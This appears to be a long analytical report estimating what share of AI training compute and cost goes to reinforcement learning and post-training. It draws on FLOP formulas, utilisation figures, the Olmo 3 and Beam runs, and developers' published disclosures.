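A model performs about 2N FLOP to produce one token, where N is the number of active parameters, meaning the weights it uses for that token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights at a time, so it has just 23.4 billion active parameters. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, with 2N to process the token and 4N to work out how each weight should change. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses the same two figures and adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. That term grows with the length of the text, so 2N and 6N are a little low for long attempts.

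Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations. For reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues count 10N per rollout token: 2N for generation, 2N for the reference model and 6N for training. Without a reference model, the total is 8N.

An invented example shows what this means for the post-training share. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 trillion rollout tokens:

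| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating rollouts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 2 × 10²³ |
| Reference model | 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 2 × 10²³ |
| Training on rollouts | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 6 × 10²³ |

Reinforcement learning comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, about 8% of the total. Without the reference model it would be about 6%.

This count leaves out some of the work in real runs. Grading attempts with a large model can take more compute than generating them. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model under several kinds of reward. When simple rules gave the reward, the updates took about 72% of the reinforcement learning FLOP in the best runs. When a 7-billion-parameter grader read every step of the reasoning, the updates took about 44%. Reflection's judge needed much less compute than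 this because it read only the final code of attempts that had already passed.

Attempts that the developer discards also use 2N operations per token, but the model isn't trained on them. Long exchanges add more compute. Whenever Beam's weights changed, the generators had to process the earlier part of each conversation again before the model's next turn. For much of the run, they processed more new input tokens than they generated, even though they reused stored results for over 94% of the input.

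None of this changes the FLOP share much. If the extra work doubled the 4N used for generation and the reference model in the invented example, reinforcement learning would rise from 8% of total FLOPs to about 10%.

### From FLOP to dollars

Developers pay for chip time, so reinforcement learning's share of the cost also depends on utilisation. If the chips in the invented example reach 30% utilisation in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, each FLOP of reinforcement learning takes three times as much chip time. At $2 an hour for the chip that Denain and Wu assume, pretraining takes 11.2 million GPU-hours and costs $22.5 million, while reinforcement learning takes 2.8 million GPU-hours and costs $5.6 million. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 8% of the FLOP but 20% of the cost.

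The 10% utilisation figure for reinforcement learning is a guess, and reinforcement learning's share of the cost depends heavily on it. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The appendix range is probably a better guide to what they ran, because the appendix describes the simulation in more detail and treats its figures as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a distribution. With pretraining utilisation at 23%, roughly the middle of their range for that stage, reinforcement learning in the invented example would account for 9% of the cost at 20% utilisation and 66% at 1%.

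Pretraining utilisation is uncertain too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts it at 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. After accounting for time lost to crashes and repeated work, the chips did useful arithmetic at about 15% of their peak over the whole period, excluding 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other things. The comparable figure for Beam's reinforcement learning is not public. If it was not far below 15%, the gap between FLOP and dollars was smaller for Beam than in the invented example.

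### Why generation is slow

When a model trains on existing text, the chips can process all the tokens of a passage together. An attempt has to come out one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. For every new token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, and the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *EfficientRollout* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up generation, estimates the time as the larger of two quantities:

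time ≈ max(bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth, FLOP ÷ arithmetic speed)

For a model with N weights stored at two bytes each, generating one token of one attempt requires reading about 2N bytes and performing about 2N FLOP, or one FLOP per byte. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. Working on many attempts at once helps, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 30 attempts in progress, though, the chip could still reach only about 10% of its peak speed.

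Mixture-of-experts models make this harder. Each token in Beam uses 23.4 billion weights, but different tokens use different ones, so a large batch needs nearly all 501.3 billion. To match the arithmetic per byte of a model that uses all its weights for every token, the generators would need about 21 times as many attempts in progress.

Memory limits how many attempts the chips can handle together. Each attempt needs its own store of intermediate results, called a key-value cache, which grows as the text gets longer. The chips have to read this cache as well as the weights. Beam's software also kept an attempt's place reserved while the model waited for a tool to finish. When Reflection added more attempts than its generators could serve, the generators took longer and produced no more text.

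Chips in this state can look fully occupied. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that the ordinary measure of how busy a chip is can stay high while its model FLOP utilisation (MFU) falls. Training logs can also mislead. *verl*, a widely used program for reinforcement learning, reports utilisation only for the update, and *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that this leaves out generation and the reference model. A developer who quoted that number for the whole stage would make the stage look much more efficient than it was.

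Attempts also vary greatly in length. *EfficientRollout* found that generation took nearly 70% of the time on average, and that a few long answers often held up the rest while most of the arithmetic capacity sat unused. The median attempt in Beam's training took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. Roughly one training step in five included an attempt that lasted over six hours.

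Developers have two main ways to avoid waiting for the slowest attempt. One is continuous batching, in which the generator starts a new attempt as soon as another finishes. Olmo 3's attempts averaged 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of about 32,000, and Ettinger and colleagues calculate that fixed batches would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. The other is asynchronous training, in which the generators keep writing while the trainer updates the weights. Some attempts then come from an older version of the model, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the main difficulties as keeping training stable and preserving a useful learning signal. In Beam's run, the tokens were on average five versions behind the trainer. The training runs for Beam, Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super also changed the generators' weights while attempts were still under way,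 which *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) calls critical for speed.

Even with these methods, generation needs most of the chips. Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 generator chips for each trainer chip, with up to 8,576 generators and 1,920 trainers. Its sandboxes ran on a separate fleet of more than 20 clusters, which a count of GPU-hours for training and generation would not include.

### What Olmo 3 used

The measurements that Morrison and colleagues made for Olmo 3 show how these effects add up in practice. The shared base of the 32-billion-parameter models took 1,120,912 GPU-hours, including one stage of supervised fine-tuning. The further post-training of 32B Think took 96,561:

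| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of post-training GPU-hours | Share of post-training energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training (DPO) | 661 | 1% | 1% |
| RLVR, training | 27,400 | 28% | 12% |
| RLVR, generation | 68,500 | 71% | 87% |

Generation has a larger share of the energy than of the GPU-hours because the trainer chips sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for attempts. They drew only 130 to 220 watts each, compared with about 600 for the generator chips. The 600 watts is an estimate, so generation's 87% share of the energy is approximate, but generation would use most of the energy under any reasonable estimate. Training uses more FLOP than generation, because training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it.

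Morrison and colleagues say that adding generators would have helped only up to a point, because the trainer still had to wait for very long attempts. Ettinger and colleagues say that generation used about five times as much GPU capacity as training, allowing for idle time. Based on their own figures, the ratio seems closer to ten, since 20 servers were generating while the 8 training servers were busy only a quarter of the time.

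The same data give a rough estimate of utilisation. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 28% of what the chips could have done in that stage's 1,050,287 GPU-hours. During RLVR, the trainer processed 18.7 billion rollout tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, this comes to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.8% of what the chips could have done in that stage's 95,900 GPU-hours. The trainer chips reached about 15% while they were working, so most of the shortfall came from idle time and generation.

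The 1.8% utilisation figure is probably too low. It implies that each generator chip produced only 76 tokens a second, which seems too few for the power it drew. The generators may have produced many attempts that never reached the trainer, for instance because every attempt in a group received the same grade. If they produced five times as many tokens as the trainer used, utilisation would be about 3%.

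Applying these figures to the invented example shows how much depends on utilisation. The FLOP share is 8% in every row:

| Source of the utilisation figures | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Wu, middle of main-text range | 23% | 10% | 16% |
| Invented example | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Denain and Wu, middle of appendix range | 23% | 3.2% | 38% |
| Olmo 3, calculated from GPU-hours | 28% | 1.8% | 56% |

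A frontier developer probably uses its chips more efficiently than the last row implies. Ai2 trained on servers with eight chips each, while Reflection used racks in which 72 chips share fast connections. Spreading a model over more chips leaves more memory for attempts, so the chips can work on more attempts each time they read the weights. Reflection also had far more reason to tune its software, because it assigned about 10,500 chips to reinforcement learning. But even in the first row, the share is twice what counting FLOP gives.

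### Why development doubles the share

Across all the Olmo 3 models, reinforcement learning took 115,142 of the 1,485,329 GPU-hours in the final runs, or 7.8%. With development included, it took 1,412,630 of 8,335,040, or 17%. As with post-training as a whole, the share roughly doubles because Ai2 experimented far more, relative to its final runs, than it did in pretraining:

| Stage | Share of final runs | Share with development | Total ÷ final runs |
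|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 86.5% | 48.9% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 4.2% | 29.8% | 39.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 1.6% | 4.4% | 15.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.8% | 16.9% | 12.3 |

Ai2's total compute, including experiments, was 5.6 times that of its final runs. For reinforcement learning alone the multiple was 12.3, so reinforcement learning's share of total compute was a little over twice its share of final-run compute. If Ai2 had experimented with reinforcement learning in the same proportion to final runs as it did with pretraining, reinforcement learning would have taken about 5% of all compute.

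Morrison and colleagues attribute the repeated runs to work on reward design, generation strategies and training settings. Unlike its pretraining runs, Ai2's final reinforcement learning runs were cheap enough to repeat at close to full size.

Development would probably look smaller if it were measured in FLOP instead of chip time. Denain and Wu expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The 17% is therefore a good measure of the chip time Ai2 used, but not of the arithmetic those chips performed.

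The doubling may not carry over to a developer whose final reinforcement learning run is as large as its pretraining, since it could not afford to repeat that run a dozen times either. Beam is the best available comparison. Its main jobs made more than 80 million attempts, and the whole post-training effort, including trial runs and a later distillation stage, made more than 100 million. If those round numbers are close, everything outside the main jobs added about a quarter more attempts. At Ai2, development added more than eleven times the GPU-hours of the final reinforcement learning runs. Reflection's total may leave out earlier research, and some attempts use more compute than others, but a gap this large suggests that the ratio of experiments to final runs falls as the final run grows.

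## How much of training compute developers say goes to post-training

Most developers publish far less about their training than Ai2 or Reflection do. When they mention post-training compute at all, they usually give a single ratio, often without stating the unit or what they counted.

The table lists seven of these disclosures by date. The figures for InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1 come from their developers' papers, and the figure for a later DeepSeek model comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown by stage for a model from the information company Thomson Reuters. xAI made its claim about Grok 4 at a launch event. The last two claims come from *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) and *Introducing Composer 2.5*, announcements by Cursor, which sells a code editor and trains coding models for it.

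| Date | Model | Post-training share | Unit | What it covers | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | 1.6% | FLOP | final reinforcement learning run | research paper |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 50%, taken literally | not stated | reinforcement learning | launch slide |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | dollars of chip rental | final runs | research paper |
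| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 9% | not stated | not stated | technical report |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | over 50% | not stated | not stated | company blog |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | up to 85% | not stated | includes continued pretraining | product announcement |
| August 2026 | Thomson-1.0-Large | 59% | GPU-hours | final runs, without the original pretraining | technical report |

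Where a developer compared post-training with pretraining, the table gives post-training as a share of the two combined, so 10% of pretraining becomes 9% of the total. The listed shares rise from under 2% to more than half in four years. Post-training's share probably did rise, but the size of the rise is uncertain because the rows measure such different things.

### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-V3.2

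OpenAI used about 60 petaflop/s-days of compute for reinforcement learning on the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, compared with 3,640 to pretrain its base model, GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Reinforcement learning was therefore about 1.6% of the total, and supervised fine-tuning, which used another 4.9 petaflop/s-days, brings post-training's share to about 1.8%.

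DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, was built on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. Training R1 cost about $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million DeepSeek had spent on V3, so R1's share of the total was about 5%. This is one of the few cases where both figures use the same unit, because DeepSeek priced both at $2 per GPU-hour. Both figures leave out wages and earlier research.

DeepSeek reports that its post-training compute budget for V3.2 was "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". If DeepSeek measured both in chip time, post-training took at least 9% of their combined total. If it counted FLOP, and its chips were a third as efficient in post-training as in pretraining, post-training's share of chip time would be at least 23%.

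It is also unclear whether DeepSeek counted only the original pretraining run or also the continued pretraining for V3.2. DeepSeek started from the base model of an earlier version, V3.1-Terminus, and continued pretraining it on about 946 billion tokens to introduce a form of attention that requires less compute.

Post-training compute is harder to define. DeepSeek first used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search. These models wrote training examples for the final model, which then went through its own reinforcement learning. Users receive only the final model, but creating those examples required the compute spent on the specialists. If DeepSeek left that compute out of its 10% figure, the true share is higher.

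DeepSeek gives the figure while arguing that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because open-model developers spent too little on post-training. This suggests DeepSeek believed its closed competitors were spending more than 10%, but it had no access to their budgets.

### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with a slide on which the bar for reinforcement learning was as large as the bar for pretraining. In writing, the company described the reinforcement learning as being "at pretraining scale". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, pointed out that the slide had no labels on its vertical axis and that nobody should treat it as precise (Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*).

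xAI also said that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to The Information. If the slide is accurate and both models had the same amount of pretraining, then reinforcement learning took about 9% of Grok 3's compute and 50% of Grok 4's. But the tenfold increase can't confirm the 50%, because xAI did not say how much it had used for Grok 3.

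The claim is easier to believe for chip time than for FLOP. At 10N FLOP per rollout token and 6N per pretraining token, the two stages use the same number of FLOP when:

rollout tokens = 0.6 × pretraining tokens

xAI has not said how many tokens Grok 4 was pretrained on or how many tokens each reinforcement learning attempt used. Assuming 20 trillion pretraining tokens and 50,000 tokens per attempt, matching pretraining's compute would take 12 trillion rollout tokens, or 240 million attempts. That is three times as many attempts as Reflection's main jobs made for Beam a year later. If reinforcement learning ran at a third of pretraining's utilisation, matching pretraining's chip time would take 4 trillion tokens, or 80 million attempts.

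Equal chip time would mean a much smaller share of FLOP:

| Reinforcement learning's utilisation compared with pretraining's | Share of chip time | Share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| One third | 50% | 25% |
| One fifth | 50% | 17% |

Grok 4's launch prices give a rough reason to consider the last row. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If prices are proportional to chip time, generating a token takes about five times as much chip time as reading one. The gap is probably smaller for reinforcement learning as a whole, because its model updates use chips more efficiently than generation does.

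xAI's phrase could also mean that reinforcement learning ran on as many chips as pretraining, without running for as long. In that case, the share could be well below half even in chip time. The slide suggests otherwise, but a bar without a scale is weak evidence.

For estimating costs, it is more useful to interpret the claim as being about chip time. If xAI used as much chip time for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the compute for the two stages cost about the same, even if their FLOP counts differed. The public evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that Grok 4's reinforcement learning was unusually large for mid-2025 and may have cost as much as its pretraining.

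### Composer 1.5 and 2.5

In February 2026, Cursor said it had used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model. It had started from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 and increased reinforcement learning twentyfold. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, Composer 1's reinforcement learning must have used at least 5% as much compute as pretraining.

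Cursor's statement is clearer than xAI's because it directly compares pretraining and post-training. But Cursor did not name the base model, give a compute figure for either stage, or say whether its post-training compute included experiments. Without the base model's identity, "more than pretraining" could mean a large post-training run or a base model that took little compute to pretrain.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and says that 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL". Post-training's share was probably lower than 85%, because the "additional training" probably includes a lot of continued pretraining, as it did for Composer 2, which used the same base.

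*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor's research team, describes the stages of training. Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code. Most of the compute in this stage went into sequences of about 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended them to 256,000 tokens, and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning followed. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks came last. To test the value of continued pretraining, Cursor applied it to a smaller Qwen model using three amounts of compute, then put each version through an identical reinforcement learning run. The versions with lower prediction error after continued pretraining and fine-tuning earned higher rewards, so Cursor had good reason to devote a lot of compute to continued pretraining.

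Cursor does not split the 85% between continued pretraining and post-training, but Moonshot's figures help set some limits. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens. Moonshot then trained on about 15 trillion more to make the next version, which it describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The usual formula gives:

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3.05 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

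If that is the other 15%, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and Cursor's share was 3.3 × 10²⁵. Reinforcement learning alone would need about 104 trillion rollout tokens to use that much. That is more than two billion attempts of 50,000 tokens each, which is hard to believe for one final run, so Cursor probably measured chip time, included its experiments, or did both. If reinforcement learning ran at a tenth of pretraining's utilisation, about 10 trillion rollout tokens would account for Cursor's 85% of the chip time.

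Even so, post-training probably accounts for more than half of Composer 2.5's compute. For it to fall below half, continued pretraining would have to account for at least 35 of Cursor's 85 percentage points. Continued pretraining uses chips about as efficiently as ordinary pretraining, so using that much compute would take about 71 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Moonshot used to pretrain the base model. That seems far too many for a stage meant to specialise an existing model in code.

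This conclusion depends on Cursor having measured its own work and Moonshot's in the same way, which may not be true. Moonshot's token counts don't include its experiments and failed runs. If half of the compute Cursor counted went into experiments, Cursor's share of the two companies' final-run compute would be 74%, not 85%. Some of Moonshot's 15% may also be post-training, because Moonshot post-trained Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning and Cursor may have started from the finished model.

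Cursor also has a commercial reason to emphasise its own contribution, since anyone can download Kimi K2.5. The calculation for its next model will not benefit from another company's pretraining. Cursor is training that model from scratch with SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, so the two companies will have to pay for the pretraining themselves. Cursor expects to use ten times as much total compute.

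### Reports with a figure for every stage

Technical reports from smaller developers often give GPU-hours for each stage, which makes their post-training shares much easier to check. The table below adds models from three of these reports to the Thomson models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model that its developers pretrained themselves. The other models, including those in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), started from existing models.

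| Model | Starting point | Post-training GPU-hours / total | Post-training share | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | random weights | 4,000 / 253,000 | 1.6% | not separated |
| Indic-first model | existing model | 17,968 / 53,227 | 34% | 1.4% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | existing model | 51,505 / 87,842 | 59% | 57% |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | existing model | 23,119 / 35,207 | 66% | 65% |
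| CantoneseLLM v2, two sizes | existing models | at least 1,697 / 2,024 | at least 84% | 84% |

Much of the difference between EngGPT2 and the other models arises because its developers did their own pretraining, which took about 235,000 GPU-hours. The other developers started from models that were already pretrained, so their totals don't include that compute.

The share also depends on the training recipe. In the Indic-first model, most of the post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and the released reinforcement learning run lasted only 40 steps. The main reinforcement learning stage lasted 300 steps for the larger Cantonese model and 400 for the smaller one, and generation took more than 80% of the time at both sizes.

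The developers also report failed work differently. The Indic-first total excludes discarded runs, retries and experiments. The Cantonese developers report 775 GPU-hours of failed attempts at reinforcement learning. Counting these would raise reinforcement learning's share from 84% to 88%.

EngGPT2 also shows that post-training's share of compute depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Post-training took 1.6% of the GPU-hours but only about 0.6% of the FLOP, because the chips ran further below their peak than in pretraining. The developers report 21% of peak for pretraining, and their figures for post-training work out at 8%.

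Thomson is the most informative of these reports, because Thomson Reuters started from a much larger model and published the hardware and running time for every stage. Chen and colleagues built the large version on Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already been through post-training. They describe its further training as follows:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Utilisation they assume | FLOP |
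|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 36,337 | 85% | 2.50 × 10²³ |
| Preference training (DPO), two rounds | 1,002 | 66% | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 13,312 | 35% | 3.8 × 10²² |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 30,751 | 56% | 1.40 × 10²³ |
| Models grading the attempts | 6,441 | 35% and 56% | 2.6 × 10²² |

Chen and colleagues estimate that post-training took 59% of the GPU-hours but 45% of the FLOP. The GPU-hours are the better guide because the FLOP share depends on utilisation figures that seem too high. Beam and Olmo 3 reached only 21% and 28% utilisation in pretraining, so 85% is hard to accept as a fraction of peak arithmetic speed. It looks more like a measure of how often the chips were busy. Chen and colleagues also applied utilisation figures from the small model's training to the large one, with an uncertainty of about 17 percentage points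 for the first reinforcement learning stage and 19 for the second. If utilisation were 30% for continued pretraining and DPO and 10% for reinforcement learning, post-training's share of FLOP would be about 33%.

Adding Alibaba's pretraining would change the share far more. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token. Suppose that Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess:

6 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

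Thomson Reuters' post-training would then be about 6% of all the FLOP behind the model, even with the high utilisation figures. Including Alibaba's own post-training would increase both the post-training compute and the total by an unknown amount. For comparing Thomson with a model trained from scratch, 6% is a better guide than 59%, which describes only how Thomson Reuters divided its own chip time.

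Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final run at under $450,000, of which post-training would be about $260,000 if every GPU-hour cost the same. They estimate that the whole development cost about $40 million, including staff, experiments, vendors and the experts who helped create the training data. The final run was about 1% of that total. Much of the rest went into research and infrastructure that Thomson Reuters can use again, and Chen and colleagues don't divide the remaining spending between training stages.

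Larger open developers do not always give such a breakdown. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 104 billion active parameters and extensive reinforcement learning, but does not give the compute used at each stage. According to a commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot combined the abilities of nine teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, in one final model. The commentary also reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes across training and evaluation.

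That number alone doesn't determine the share. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens and each sandbox corresponds to one training attempt, reinforcement learning would account for about 3% of the FLOP at 10,000 tokens per attempt and about 36% at 200,000. Some sandboxes were only for evaluation, and some attempts may not have needed one, so even this range may be too narrow.

### OpenAI and the other closed developers

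The public has only outside estimates for OpenAI's reasoning models. Denain and Wu put post-training for the early ones at 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, or 1% to 23% of total training compute, but they chose that range as an input to their cost model and did not measure it.

If OpenAI reused GPT-4o's base for several generations of models, as SemiAnalysis has reported, the share also depends on how an analyst assigns the cost of that base. Take a base that costs $60 million and four successive models that each receive $20 million of post-training:

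| Treatment of the base model | Post-training share for each model |
|---|---|
| Charge the full $60 million to each model | 25% |
| Divide the $60 million equally among the four | 57% |
| Count only new spending after the base exists | 100% |

The first answer describes the compute needed to recreate one of the models from scratch. The second comes closest to how OpenAI divided its money over the four models, and the third describes the cost of the next release. Grok 4 raises the same problem if xAI built it on Grok 3's base, which is consistent with the slide's equal pretraining bars.

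In the best-known estimate for a single model, Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI believes OpenAI could improve its models faster by scaling up post-training on a smaller base model than by post-training one as large as GPT-4.5. This fits the general move towards post-training, but Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's decisions, and OpenAI has not confirmed how much compute either model used.

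The estimate also does little to narrow down GPT-5's post-training share. If pretraining its base model took a quarter of the compute of GPT-4.5's whole final run, OpenAI could have used up to three times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining without GPT-5's total exceeding GPT-4.5's. The post-training share could then be anything from close to zero to 75%. The upper limit on GPT-5's total compute is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's cost range for GPT-4.5's final run is wide.

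OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a post-training share for any of their current flagship models. Outsiders can't calculate one either, because they would need the number of active parameters, the pretraining tokens, the number and length of reinforcement learning attempts, and the chip-hours for each stage. The compute total in Anthropic's stock market filing is too broad to help. Even if the three companies released their GPU-hours, outsiders couldn't calculate a share that includes human data, because none of the companies has published what it spends on that data for a particular model.

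The companies that publish high shares are not a random sample. xAI and Cursor were advertising the scale of their reinforcement learning, and Cursor and Thomson Reuters each started from a model that someone else had pretrained. A developer that pretrains a very large new base model could spend more on post-training than any of them and still have a much lower share.

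## Whether the share will keep rising

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute rose quickly because it started from almost nothing. If pretraining stays the same size while reinforcement learning grows tenfold at a time, the share and the total change like this:

| Reinforcement learning ÷ pretraining | Reinforcement learning's share | Increase in total compute from the row above |
|---|---|---|
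| 0.01 | 1% | |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 91% | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 99% | 9.2 times |

Early increases in post-training spending add little to a model's total cost, but later ones multiply the total and barely raise post-training's share of it. A developer has reason to make those later increases only if spending the money on pretraining would improve the model less, or if it can no longer expand pretraining.

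### The best split in a chess experiment

Shen and colleagues measured this trade-off with their chess models. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right. They ran reinforcement learning from 36 starting points, covering four model sizes and different amounts of pretraining.

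The results roughly fit this equation:

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the proportion of fairly hard puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt, and C is the FLOP spent on reinforcement learning. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The term f(L) is the model's score after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. Models with a lower loss score higher, and models that saw more pretraining tokens improve faster, so pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive.

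Shen and colleagues combined this equation with a formula that predicts L from the model's size and its number of pretraining tokens. For each budget from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, they could then score about 400 ways of splitting it without training the models. The predicted best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of FLOP for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. In actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the share in the best runs also rose, from 5% to 32%, as the budget grew.

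A simple case helps explain the rise. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining adds a fixed gain *a*, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds a fixed gain *b*. The best share is then the same at every budget:

best reinforcement learning share = b ÷ (a + b)

In the chess models, the gains from extra pretraining shrank as budgets grew, while g rose with the number of pretraining tokens. Both changes favour reinforcement learning.

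The larger model has 13.6 times as many parameters as the smaller one, which by Shen and colleagues' fit corresponds to about 60 times the pretraining compute. The best share rose eight percentage points over that range, or about 4.4 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Frontier runs of 10²⁶ FLOP are five tenfold steps beyond the top of the chess range. If the trend continued in a straight line that far, the best share would be around half.

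That figure is not very reliable. When Shen and colleagues left out all the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted their results from the smaller models, the typical error was 0.048, about three times the error for any other size. Many splits near the best one score almost as well, so the best split is uncertain even within the measured range. Extra data lowers the loss much faster in chess than in ordinary language. Extending the trend in a straight line would also eventually put the share above 100%. Shen and colleagues present the result as a guide to trends near the conditions they tested.

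They also checked a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics. A lower pretraining loss again predicted better results after reinforcement learning, and more pretraining tokens predicted faster improvement. This supports the form of the equation outside chess, but they did not estimate the best split for that model.

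The answer also depends on whether the goal is to solve a puzzle reliably or at least once in several attempts. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger chess models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Reinforcement learning mainly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally, although on hard puzzles it also led them to correct moves that had been very unlikely before.

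The 28% is a share of FLOP, and reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than the rest of training. If it costs three times as much, 28% of the FLOP would take 54% of the chip time. But a developer with a fixed dollar budget would buy less reinforcement learning at that price, so it would not choose that split. In Shen and colleagues' equation, tripling the price lowers every split's score by about the same number of points, so the best share of spending stays near 28% and the share of FLOP falls to about 11%.

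### Balancing training against use

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on AI chips at Google, estimates a higher share using a much rougher method. He explained it in an April 2026 blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in MatX. Pope argued that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum tends to be lowest where the two are equal. For example, when x is positive, x + 1/x is smallest at x = 1, where both terms are 1.

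Pope applied this rule to pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running the finished model for users). If each takes a third of the compute budget, reinforcement learning is half of the training cost. Patel suggested that training as a whole might equal inference instead, which gives 25%, 25% and 50%, and Pope accepted that this was just as valid. The post-training share is the same under either split. Pope also assumed that generation is about 30% as efficient as pretraining. If that holds for all of reinforcement learning, half of the training cost is about 23% of the training FLOP.

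Making the two costs equal is only a rule of thumb for minimizing their sum. For example, if one cost grows in proportion to x and the other falls as 1/x², their sum is lowest when the first is twice the second. Pope said a proper answer would need scaling laws that only the developers have.

His argument does show why heavy reinforcement learning need not crowd out pretraining. A smaller model trained on more text costs less each time it attempts a training task or answers a user. The usual rule for making the best use of pretraining compute alone, Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Pope guessed that such a model might serve 200 trillion tokens in two months. Patel had heard that a frontier model was pretrained on 150 trillion tokens, a figure he admitted was poorly sourced. If these guesses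 are roughly right, developers pretrain their models on up to 100 times as much text as the rule implies, partly because reinforcement learning requires so many attempts.

### How much another tenfold buys

The strongest doubts about further growth come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He compared two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1, showing how its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with compute. Using 100 times as much inference compute, which let the model run for longer on each problem, raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

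At half the slope, reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The charts roughly fit this. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning compute based on the o1 figures, and 7,400 times based on a later chart that covers both o1 and its successor, o3. Ord's figure is a round number based on one company's results on one kind of test.

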